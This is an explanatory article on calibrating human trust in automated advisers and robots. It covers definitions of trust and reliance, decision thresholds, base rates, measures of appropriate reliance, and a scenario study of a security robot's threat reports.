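# Calibrating trust in automated recommendations: confidence in a robot's analysis and willingness to act on its advice

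## What trust, confidence and reliance mean

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in an automated system matches how well the system actually performs. It is a topic in human factors research, the branch of psychology and engineering that studies how people work with machines. Research on it began with autopilots, factory controllers and alarms, and later extended to robots and AI advisers. In each case, a person has to decide how much to rely on the machine. Researchers can ask people how sure they are that the machine is right, ask them what they would do, or watch what they do. These methods often give different results, partly because researchers have used "trust" to mean a belief, an attitude, an intention or an act.

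Suppose a scout robot has searched a damaged building, detected no dangerous chemicals and reported that the building is safe. Its human partner must decide whether to enter without protective gear, a choice much like the one Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) gave participants in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*. Her confidence in the analysis is the probability she gives to the report being correct, say nine in ten. Her trust in the robot is a broader attitude towards it as a helper, which she has built up over earlier missions and will carry into the next one. Her willingness to act is the answer she would give if asked how likely she was to go in without the gear, which is distinct from the act of going in.

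Trust in a robot, confidence in its report, stated willingness to follow its advice and actual reliance on that advice can each change without the others. Suppose a robot tells a rescuer that she can enter a building without protective gear. She may distrust the robot but be confident in this report because she can see people through a window walking about unharmed. She may be 90% sure the report is right and still wear the gear, because a 10% chance of breathing poison is a lot to accept for comfort. She may tell her commander that she will go in without the gear, then reach for the mask at the door. If the gear is back in the truck and someone inside is calling for help, she may go in unprotected even though she thinks the report is worthless. An observer who recorded only her follow rate, the share of her decisions that match the robot's advice, would count that last decision as agreement.

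### Trust as an attitude, trust as a willingness

Research on automation mostly treats trust as an attitude. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) defined it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. To distinguish trust from related concepts, they used a scheme from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. The partner's estimate that the robot is right about this building is a belief, her willingness to enter is an intention, and entering because of the report is a behaviour, called reliance.

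Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". A person's intention to rely on a system also depends on workload, perceived risk, the effort of switching the system on, and self-confidence, meaning the person's confidence in doing the task without the system. Time pressure or a wrongly configured machine can then prevent the person from acting on that intention. For example, an operator may trust a controller and intend to use it, but run out of time to engage it. If researchers called reliance itself "trust", they would attribute the effects of these other factors to trust.

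Self-confidence gets particular attention in their review. In one study, a car navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were more confident in themselves, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. In another, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic aid, although the aid's performance was based on their own and exactly as good. Reliance can also exceed trust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI systems but turned to the AI more readily, because it was available at two in the morning and nobody would see their mistakes. Because so many other factors influence reliance, what people report about a system should only partly predict how much they rely on it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' questionnaire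 scores for reliance on an AI system correlated moderately with their tendency to follow its recommendations.

Lee and See sort the information that trust rests on into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, including its record, such as a robot having been right about the last forty buildings. Process is how the system works and whether its methods suit the situation. A partner who knows that the robot's sensor cannot detect carbon monoxide has a process reason to doubt it, and its success in other buildings should not remove that doubt. Purpose is why the designers built the system and whether people are using it as intended, so a robot made to find nerve agents deserves less trust at a house fire. People do not acquire these kinds of information in a fixed order. Operators who had read what an automatic controller was for began with trust based on purpose,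 before they had seen it do anything. Trust based on only one of the three tends to be fragile.

In management research, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, based on the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. This places trust one step further along Ajzen and Fishbein's chain, at the intention, which still comes before the act. A supervisor who is willing to let an employee handle an important account takes no risk until handing it over. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed that people take such a risk if their trust exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation for reasons unrelated to the other party.

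Mayer and colleagues were writing about people in firms, and they limited their definition of trust to parties that seem to act with a will of their own. In their sense, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. A scout robot may or may not fit this definition, but AI researchers have kept using the idea. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), for example, describes trust as accepting vulnerability and reliance as acting on advice. Philosophers often distinguish trust from reliance differently. On the usage set out in *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), a person can rely on an alarm clock or a climbing rope, and trust is reliance plus something more. Trust would then always include reliance, whereas for Lee and See either can occur without the other.

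Mayer and colleagues follow the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who says people have confidence when they don't consider alternatives, as when they leave the house each morning without a weapon. Someone who thinks a robot's report is 90% likely to be right is confident in a different sense, because they have already considered that it may be wrong.

In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) link the attitude to the willingness by placing the attitude first. A driver says she trusts her navigation system to find the best route in rush hour, then stays on her usual road. Her statement expresses an attitude, but before forming an intention she compared how the trip would probably go if she followed the system and if she did not. The model counts all her expectations about going without the system as perceived risk, including her faith in her own reading of the traffic. The older proposal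 gave no common unit for judging whether trust exceeded risk. Wisniewski and colleagues fill this gap by describing both as spreads of possible outcomes, from arriving early to arriving late, though they advise researchers against trying to measure those spreads in full. Two partners with identical trust in the scout robot can therefore make different choices at the door, perhaps because one has asthma and stands to lose more from a bad report.

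### Misuse, disuse and calibration

The usual terms for the two ways of relying badly on automation, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is over-reliance. In one of Lee and See's examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned. Disuse is neglect or underuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms, which often occur because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is.

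Misuse and disuse are behaviours. Lee and See describe the attitude behind them in terms of calibration, the correspondence between a person's trust and the system's capabilities. If a robot is right nine times in ten, a partner who thinks it is right nine times in ten has well-calibrated trust, while one who thinks it never errs overtrusts it. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Suppose the robot is right 95% of the time in clear air and 60% of the time in smoke, but the partner estimates 80% and 75%. Her resolution is poor, even though her average estimate over equal numbers of clear and smoky buildings is exactly right.

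Specificity can be functional or temporal. Functional specificity means trusting the parts of a system separately, for instance the robot's gas sensor but not its camera. Temporal specificity means that trust follows changes as they happen. The partner stops trusting the gas sensor while it is wet and trusts it again once it has dried. People seem to be better at functional specificity. In the experiments Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller lowered operators' trust in that controller but not in similar, independent ones. However, trust lagged behind changes in the machine's performance, falling gradually after a fault and recovering gradually after the repair.

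Even accurate trust can lead to a bad decision. Wisniewski and colleagues describe a driver who judges the navigation system correctly but underrates her own ability to find a way through traffic, so she follows the system when she should have kept to her route.

### Warnings and all-clears

A robot's warnings and all-clears can differ greatly in reliability, which a single overall figure doesn't show. For example, the scout might survey 100 buildings, 20 of them dangerous, and give a warning at 18 of the dangerous ones and 12 of the safe ones. Of its 30 warnings, 18 are right, or 60%. Of its 70 all-clears, 68 are right, or 97%. Overall, the robot is right 86% of the time, which overstates the reliability of its warnings and understates that of its all-clears.

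Meyer suggested in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) that people's trust in a warning system might have two dimensions, corresponding to compliance and reliance, and developed the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance is acting when the system reports a danger, and reliance, in this narrower sense, is not acting when it reports nothing wrong. Most writers use "reliance" for acting on any output, so "compliance with warnings" and "reliance on all-clears" are clearer terms. The scout's report is an all-clear, and entering without gear would be reliance on it.

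People do not keep compliance (obeying warnings) entirely separate from reliance (relaxing after all-clears), although in principle each should depend only on how often its own kind of signal is right. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, had 60 students search blurred grids of digits for a 3, with a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat" before each image. In two of the four groups, the green cues were right 90% of the time. Students relied on these green cues if their red cues were right 95% of the time, but showed no sign of using them if the red cues were right only 75% of the time. Changing the accuracy of the green cues had no detectable effect on responses to the red, though with about 15 students in a group, the study could have missed a modest effect. All four groups would have told targets from non-targets better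 by simply following the cues.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found a similar asymmetry with 32 students who steered a cursor while watching a gauge for failures. One group had an aid that often raised false alarms but never missed a failure, and the experimenters told them so. They had no reason to check the gauge while the aid was silent. Their steering still suffered during the silences, which suggests that they were checking. Someone who is asked "how much do you trust this system?" could be thinking of either its alarms or its silences.

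### The judge-advisor procedure

Much of the behavioural evidence on advice comes from one experimental procedure, which psychologists devised to study advice between people. A participant, the "judge", gives a first answer to a problem. An "advisor" then offers an answer, and the judge answers again, free to change or not. Comparing the two answers gives a measure of influence. When the answers are numbers, researchers express it as the weight of advice:

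weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose the partner guesses that 40 people are in the building, the robot reports 60, and she settles on 45. She has moved 5 of a possible 20 towards the robot's figure, so she has given its advice a weight of 25%. Yaniv (2004) found in *Receiving Other People's Advice* that people tended to give their own opinion more weight than a human adviser's.

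Studies with an AI advisor, which surged around 2020 according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), more often ask participants to choose between categories. In a typical trial from *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, predicted one of two outcomes and rated their confidence in that prediction on a seven-point scale. They then read the AI's prediction with an explanation, predicted again and gave a second rating. Both ratings measure participants' confidence in their own answers, not in the AI's analysis. Of 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 had participants answer before they saw the advice.

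*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names the four possible results when a person's first answer and the advice disagree and one of them is right.

| First answer | Advice | What the person does | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changes to the advice | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Changes to the advice | Correct AI reliance |
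| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Incorrect self-reliance, or under-reliance |

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right (correct AI reliance) and rejecting it when it is wrong (correct self-reliance). Many studies report it as two rates. The first is how often people whose initial answer is wrong switch to the right answer when advised to, and the second is how often people whose initial answer is right keep it when the advice is wrong.

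The table leaves out trials in which the first answer and the advice agree, because an unchanged answer doesn't show whether the advice had any influence. About half the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed include these trials, using an older method that compares only the advice and the final answer. Under that method, a person who starts with a wrong answer, sees advice giving the same wrong answer and keeps it counts as over-reliant. Two experiments in which people behaved identically could therefore report quite different rates of over-reliance.

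The procedure also requires people to answer before they see the advice, which ordinary use of advice may not involve. A partner waiting outside a building does not normally commit to a verdict before the robot comes back, and doing so might make her more reluctant to change her mind. Some experiments instead show the advice together with the problem. This is closer to the scout's case, but without a first answer, researchers cannot tell whether the person followed the robot or would have gone in anyway.

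## When confidence in an analysis should lead to action

To judge whether a person relied well on advice, researchers need a standard for what the person should have done. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, provides a standard based on how likely the system is to be right and how serious each kind of mistake would be. Confidence in the analysis covers only the likelihood, so it isn't enough to determine whether to act.

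### The action threshold

Suppose a precaution costs c whether or not there is any danger, and facing the danger without it costs L. If the probability of danger is p, going without the precaution costs pL on average. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

p > c ÷ L

Weather forecasters have long used this rule, known as the cost-loss model. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, credits the rule to papers from 1952 and 1977. The weather model's developers scored its forecasts over a range of cost-loss ratios, because some users will act on a small chance of a severe event and others only when it is nearly certain.

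Suppose the scout robot's partner needs 1 minute to put on protective gear, and entering a dangerous building without it carries a penalty equivalent to 60 minutes. The gear is then worth wearing whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1/60, or about 1.7%. If the robot reports that the building is safe and she is 78% confident that it is right, there is a 22% chance of danger. The average penalty for going in unprotected is 0.22 × 60 = 13.2 minutes, while putting on the gear takes 1 minute. She should wear it unless her confidence that the building is safe exceeds 98.3%.

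On a questionnaire, this partner would report being fairly confident in the robot's analysis but unwilling to act on it, and both answers would be right. If everyone in a study faced these consequences and were between 50% and 95% confident in the report, their willingness to go in without gear should be close to zero, however much their confidence differed. A weak relationship between the two ratings therefore does not by itself show that people have misunderstood the advice.

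The threshold depends on the consequences of acting and of waiting. If someone inside is calling for help, a minute's delay might matter as much to the partner as 30 minutes of her own time. The threshold is then 50%, so with the same 78% confidence she should go straight in. Doctors' thresholds also vary between cases. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which clinicians may treat even when it is not very probable because it can kill quickly. They want to be almost certain before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

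The simple rule assumes that the precaution works perfectly. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, start from a more general version that Pauker and Kassirer developed for doctors almost 50 years ago. It uses two differences in cost. The cost of under-acting is how much worse it is to do nothing than to act when the danger is real. The cost of over-acting is how much worse it is to act than to do nothing when there is no danger. If r is the cost of under-acting divided by the cost of over-acting, then

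threshold = 1 ÷ (r + 1)

In the scout's case, under-acting loses 60 − 1 = 59 minutes and over-acting loses 1, so the threshold is again 1/60. If the partner lost 11 minutes in a dangerous building even with her gear on, under-acting would lose 60 − 11 = 49 minutes and the threshold would rise to 1/50.

People can rarely put exact numbers on how bad each kind of mistake would be, so Nixon and colleagues use the formula in reverse. Given a probability p of danger, acting is justified if under-acting is at least (1 − p) ÷ p times as bad as over-acting. With a 22% chance of danger, that ratio is about 3.5, so the partner only needs to know that under-acting is clearly more than 3.5 times as bad, not that it is 59 times as bad. Their own example is a woman who has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and about a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics would be justified if failing to treat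 were at least 16 times as bad as treating needlessly. They judge that it is not, and recommend waiting. A doctor who is 94% confident that no illness will follow can therefore reasonably do nothing, but a partner who is 94% confident that a building is safe should still put on her gear, because under-acting is more than 16 times as bad in her case.

The same rule applies to checking an AI system's output. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) considers whether to send an answer for review before releasing it. If the answer has a 30% chance of containing a fault, review is worthwhile when it costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not when it costs 40%.

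Deciding this way requires people to judge how likely something is separately from how bad a mistake would be, which they may not do. In a survey of 553 medical practitioners, which Nixon and colleagues reanalyse, Morgan and colleagues found that practitioners widely overestimated how likely patients were to have a disease, both before and after a test. One possible reason is that when doctors call a disease likely, they partly mean that it would be terrible to miss. The consequences of a mistake could similarly raise or lower people's ratings of their confidence in a robot's report.

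### Base rates

The probability that matters for the threshold is the probability of danger after the robot has reported. A robot's overall accuracy does not give this. Suppose that the robot gives a warning at 90% of dangerous buildings (its hit rate) and at 10% of safe ones (its false alarm rate), and that 5% of buildings are dangerous (the base rate). Over 1,000 buildings, it would produce these results:

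| Report | Dangerous buildings | Safe buildings | Total | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 45 | 95 | 140 | 32% |
| All-clear | 5 | 855 | 860 | 99.4% |

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same figures without the counting. In the form that Nixon and colleagues use, it works with odds:

odds after the report = likelihood ratio × odds before the report

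The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the robot gives a given report at dangerous buildings than at safe ones. For a warning, it is 90% ÷ 10% = 9. The odds of danger start at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. A warning raises them to 9 to 19, a probability of 32%. For an all-clear, the ratio is 10% ÷ 90%, or 1/9, and the odds fall to 1 to 171, a probability of 0.6%.

A single trust rating, even one that matched the robot's overall accuracy of 90%, would be wrong for both warnings and all-clears. The partner should still act on both. After a warning, the 32% chance of danger is far above her threshold of 1.7%, so she should put on the gear even though she thinks the warning is more likely false than true. After an all-clear, the 0.6% chance of danger is below the threshold, so she can leave the gear off. She should therefore act on a warning in which she has 32% confidence, even though she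 was right not to act on a report in which she had 78% confidence in the earlier example.

If the same robot works in a district where 20% of buildings are dangerous, an all-clear leaves a 2.7% chance of danger. That is above the threshold, so the partner should wear the gear whatever the robot reports, even though its hit rate, false alarm rate and overall accuracy have not changed. At this threshold, its reports can change what she should do only if between about 0.2% and 13% of buildings are dangerous.

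*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) defines the value of a piece of information as how much it raises the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker. At a 5% base rate, a partner without a robot should wear the gear every time, which takes 1,000 minutes over 1,000 buildings. With the robot, she spends 140 minutes on gear and loses 300 in the five dangerous buildings it misses, so its advice saves her 560 minutes. In the more dangerous district the advice saves her nothing, so ignoring it there would not be a mistake, though an observer might attribute her behaviour to distrust.

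### Following an imperfect aid

On a task with two options, a person using an 80% reliable aid should always follow it if she has no other information about which recommendations are wrong. She will then be right 80% of the time. Following the aid on a random 80% of occasions, a habit psychologists call probability matching, may seem like calibrated trust, but it lowers her accuracy to 68%. She is right when she follows good advice (0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time) and when she rejects bad advice (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%).

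Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give the general formula for a person who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones:

accuracy = (follow rate × aid's accuracy) + (1 − follow rate) × (1 − aid's accuracy)

If an aid is right more than half the time, people are more accurate the more often they follow it, and most accurate when they always do. For example, people who follow a 70% accurate aid 70% of the time are right 58% of the time, compared with 70% if they always follow it. The threshold rule leads to the same conclusion. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the partner should act on any recommendation that is more than 50% likely to be right, which includes every recommendation from an 80% reliable aid. A calibrated partner believes that this aid is right 80% of the time, but she doesn't have to limit herself to following it 80%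 of the time.

Schoeffer and colleagues call it under-reliance when someone follows an aid less often than it is right, and over-reliance when someone follows it more often than it is right. They do so because a perfect score requires the two rates to match. Someone who accepted every right recommendation from an 80% reliable aid and rejected every wrong one would follow it 80% of the time. But a person with an 80% follow rate can have an accuracy anywhere from 60% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they reject. Under this definition, someone who can't spot the aid's errors and sensibly follows it every time is over-relying.

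To do better than the aid, a person needs information about particular cases. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish random errors from systematic ones. Nobody can detect random errors, so if an aid makes only random errors, people should always follow it when it outperforms them on average and never when it does worse. Systematic errors follow a pattern that people may be able to learn, such as a gas sensor that fails in smoke. A person's own view of a case can also help if her mistakes are unrelated to the aid's. When she disagrees with an 80% reliable aid on a two-option question, she should keep her answer if she is justifiably more than 80% sure of it. If she is 95% sure, her answer still has an 83% chance of being right after the aid disagrees.

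Working out one's own answer also takes effort. In the model in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), people accept an AI system's recommendation unless their own chance of being right exceeds the system's by enough to justify that effort. Suppose solving a problem takes a minute and a wrong answer wastes 10 minutes more than a right one. Solving it is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of being right by at least 10 percentage points, so a person who would be right 85% of the time should still defer to an aid that is right 80% of the time. The paper treats this as a source of over-reliance because an employer wants the most accurate decisions and doesn't have to make the effort, but deferring is a sensible choice for the employee.

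### How researchers score behaviour

The simplest behavioural scores count how often people go along with advice.

follow rate = final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions

switch rate = changes from a first answer to the advice ÷ cases in which the first answer and the advice differ

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) used both, under the names agreement fraction and switch fraction. The follow rate includes cases in which the person would have made the same choice anyway, and the switch rate leaves them out. Weight of advice, the share of the distance towards the advice that a person moves, does the same job as the switch rate when answers are numbers. On a two-option question a person moves either all the way or not at all, so the average weight of advice equals the switch rate. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis prints the weight-of-advice ratio upside down, which would turn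 a weight of 25% into 400%.)

None of these scores depends on whether the advice was any good. The two rates that many studies use for appropriate reliance do, and Schemmer and colleagues defined them as follows:

relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong first answer to right advice ÷ cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

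Both measures range from 0 to 1. A person who scored 1 on both would have taken all the advice that could help her and resisted all the advice that could hurt her. Schemmer and colleagues regard this as a theoretical goal, because random errors alone would prevent anyone from reaching it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* uses the same two measures.

An example of 100 two-option decisions by one person with one aid shows how the scores fit together. In 50 cases, the person's first answer and the aid's answer are both right, and in 10 both are wrong. In 30, her first answer is wrong and the aid's is right, and she switches to the aid's answer in 18 of them. In the other 10, her first answer is right and the aid's is wrong, and she keeps her answer in 4. She doesn't change her answer when the aid agrees with it.

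Her relative AI reliance is 18/30 = 0.60 and her relative self-reliance is 4/10 = 0.40. She switched to the aid's answer in 24 of the 40 cases where they disagreed, so her switch rate is 60%. Her follow rate is 84%, because it also counts the 60 cases where they agreed. Her final accuracy is 72%, which is better than the 60% she would have reached alone but worse than the aid's 80%.

The two relative scores are most informative when read together. This person switched in 60% of the cases where switching was right and in 60% of the cases where it was wrong, so her switching shows no ability to tell good advice from bad. Anyone who switches at random will have two scores that add up to about 1, such as 0.60 and 0.40 or 0.10 and 0.90. Either score can therefore be high merely because the person switches often or seldom.

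Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, before and after seeing an AI system's verdict. In the group that saw the verdict without an explanation, participants switched to the system's answer in 30% of the cases where they were wrong and it was right (relative AI reliance), and kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong (relative self-reliance). The researchers took the 72% to mean that participants could recognise wrong advice to a high degree. But participants switched to wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice, so they seem to have been reluctant to switch at all. The researchers had also chosen the reviews so that the system was wrong on half of them, although it was 86% accurate on such reviews in general. On an ordinary mix of reviews, reluctance to switch would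 have hurt participants' accuracy far more.

### Three views of appropriate reliance

A first answer, a piece of advice and a final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis describe how three views of appropriate reliance classify these combinations. The last column of this table adds the count for each combination among the 100 decisions.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Count |
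|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental reliance | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 18 |
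| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 4 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial reliance | 50 |

The older method, called the traditional view, ignores the first answer. On a two-option task, it measures appropriate reliance by final accuracy, 72% in the example, so the score can improve even if people judge the advice no better. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) scored reliance this way and found that adding explanations to an AI system's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped participants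 tell right advice from wrong. The effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, and following more advice will raise accuracy if the advice is mostly right.

Schemmer and colleagues take the appropriateness view and leave out cases in which the person and the aid initially agreed. They argue that it matters ethically whether a system led someone into a mistake or the person would have made it anyway. The drawback is that this approach excludes 60 of the 100 decisions, including 10 in which the aid's agreement may have kept the person from reconsidering a wrong answer.

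The dominance view, which Cabitza and colleagues introduced in 2023, classifies all eight combinations by whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental. It is the least common of the three views, used in only 2 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Its vocabulary can mislead readers who are used to the other two, because it counts changing a wrong answer to match right advice as "beneficial over-reliance", while elsewhere this is the standard example of appropriate reliance.

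The person in the example has three rates of over-reliance, depending on the formula. Her rate is 80% on the traditional view, because she followed 16 of the 20 wrong recommendations, and 60% on the appropriateness view, because she gave up 6 of 10 right answers. It is 15% under the formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix, which divides those 6 cases by all 40 initial disagreements.

All three views also judge a decision by its outcome. Suppose the partner who is 78% confident in an all-clear puts on her gear, and the building proves safe. Under the traditional view, this is under-reliance because she rejected correct advice, even though she chose correctly given the stakes and what she knew. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that any definition of appropriate reliance must allow for the limited information people have when they decide.

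### Separating how much people rely from how well they choose

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines appropriate reliance by what an ideal decision-maker would do. She sees the same case as the person, along with the person's first answer and the aid's recommendation. She knows how often each answer tends to be right in cases of that kind, and she must choose one of the two. The appropriate level of reliance is how often she chooses the aid's answer when the two differ. A person over-relies if they side with the aid more often than that, and under-relies if they do so less often.

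Suppose that 32 of the 40 disagreements happen in clear air, where the aid is right 28 times, and 8 happen in smoke, where it is right only twice. Guo and colleagues' method then uses four scores.

- The baseline is what the ideal decision-maker would get by always siding with the same party. Always following the aid gives 80 right decisions and always following the person gives 60, so the baseline is 80.
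- The benchmark is her score when she can use all the information. She follows the aid in clear air (28 right) and the person in smoke (6 right). With the 50 cases in which both were right from the start, that makes 84.
- The constrained benchmark is the best score available to someone who sides with the aid exactly as often as the real person did, which was 24 times. The ideal decision-maker would use all 24 in clear air and get 21 right. Keeping the person's answer in the other 8 clear-air cases yields 1 more, and keeping it in smoke yields 6, for a total of 78.
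- The real person's score is 72.

The reliance loss is the gap between 84 and 78, which comes from siding with the aid too seldom or too often. The discrimination loss is the gap between 78 and 72, which comes from siding with it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is the amount an ideal combination of person and aid could add. That gap is 4 here, so each loss becomes 1.5.

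This resolves a contradiction that Guo and colleagues point out in the usual scores. People who do better with an aid than alone, but worse than the aid alone, seem to rely on it too little. Yet researchers who count errors case by case often find that most come from accepting wrong advice, and conclude that people rely on it too much. In the example, the person sided with the aid in 60% of disagreements, below the ideal level of 80%. But 16 of her 28 final errors match wrong advice and 12 come from rejecting right advice, so a researcher counting errors might decide to make her more sceptical. Following the aid every time would be over-reliance by Guo and colleagues' definition, but she would get 80 right instead of 72, and to reach 84 she would have to learn about the smoke.

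Measuring losses in payoffs also avoids penalizing people for departing from the "right" level of reliance when the departure makes no difference, as when the person and the aid are both guessing. Payoffs can weight some errors more heavily than others. A researcher could count a missed danger as a loss of 60 minutes and needless gear as a loss of 1 minute, so that the score reflects the action threshold.

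The method has practical limits. Guo and colleagues designed it for choices between two answers, and it does not yet cover numerical estimates, where people often settle between their own estimate and the aid's. The discrimination loss does not show whether someone misjudged the aid or their own ability. The benchmark is also hard to estimate when every case is different, as with written reviews. Calculating the best choice for each unique case from the recorded outcomes in effect uses the answers, so the result is an upper limit. Guo and colleagues used it in their main analyses and checked their conclusions by grouping similar cases together. If the extra information is worth almost nothing, the benchmark barely exceeds the baseline, and dividing by the difference produces huge or meaningless ratios.

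Guo and colleagues applied the method to data from three earlier experiments. In one, Lai and Tan asked participants to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI system was so much better at this than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from adding their judgments to the system's. The participants therefore had almost no chance of outperforming the system, whatever help they received.

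In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had not helped because they led people to rely on the system too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people sided with the system more often than was ideal, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from misjudging which questions to accept its advice on. People therefore needed help recognising the system's mistakes, and telling them to trust it less would have done little good.

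The third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some answered before seeing the AI system's assessment, and others saw the assessment along with the case. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. By Guo and colleagues' measure, answering first brought people closer to the appropriate level of reliance but made them slightly worse at choosing when to rely on the system. Participants gave both a probability of re-arrest and a yes-or-no prediction, and they did better on the probabilities. No fixed rule linked the two, so researchers could not have inferred people's decisions from the probabilities alone.

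## Scenario studies that ask for confidence and willingness to act

In a scenario study, people read about or watch a situation, then rate what they think of it and what they would do, with no consequences for them if they are wrong. Researchers can ask separately how confident people are in a robot's analysis and how willing they are to act on its advice. They can then check whether the two ratings differ when they should, such as when missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm.

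### Threat reports from a security robot

In one experiment, 118 psychology students at an American university played soldiers checking a motorcade's route for terrorist threats. Each student stopped at 24 scenes in a simulated town. Some had new buildings and few suspicious objects, while others had boarded-up windows, smoke and people who seemed ready to riot. After about 20 seconds, an unseen robot sent a text message saying whether the scene was safe or threatening, and why. The robot called 12 scenes safe and 12 threatening, and its verdict usually matched how dangerous the scene looked. For half the students, it cited physical evidence, such as heat readings or an X-ray image of a weapon. For the other half, it cited psychological evidence, such as signs of stress in the temperature of people's faces.

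After each message, the students rated how confident they were that the robot's assessment was correct, from 1 ("not at all confident") to 5 ("very confident"), and how likely they were to act on its recommendations, from 1 ("not at all likely") to 5 ("very likely"). The students were told to make the two ratings independently, and that someone could be confident in the robot's view of the threat but not in its suggested action. Before the task, they had answered a similar pair of questions about 20 written scenarios: "How confident are you that the robot's analysis of the situation is correct" and "How likely are you to base your actions on the robot's recommendations?"

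The two ratings in the simulation were almost identical. Confidence averaged 3.51 and willingness to act 3.44, a tiny but statistically significant difference. Averaged over the 24 scenes, students' confidence and willingness ratings correlated at 0.94. Nothing the researchers varied had a detectably different effect on the two, so they combined the ratings into one measure of trust for most analyses.

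Both ratings depended heavily on whether the robot's verdict fitted the scene, averaging about 4 when it did and about 2.5 when it did not. This is sensible, because a street's appearance is a clue to the base rate of danger. But the students never learned whether the robot was right, and the researchers had no objective standard for how much the students should have trusted it, so we can't tell how well calibrated their trust was.

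The kind of evidence the robot cited made no overall difference. It mattered in only one scene, a quiet one with office buildings and seven people near a bus stop, which the robot called threatening. Students trusted this warning more when the robot cited an X-ray image of a weapon than when it cited agitated speech that they could not hear. No other scene combined a warning with so few signs of danger, so the result may be specific to this scene.

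If the students had been thinking about consequences, their willingness to act should have been higher, relative to their confidence, for warnings than for all-clears, because a wrong all-clear could get someone in the motorcade killed, while a false alarm might only delay it. The researchers detected no such difference. This may be because the scenario attached no consequences to either mistake. The messages, as the researchers describe them, also gave a verdict and a reason but no specific action, so students may have taken "acting on the recommendation" to mean little more than agreeing with the verdict.

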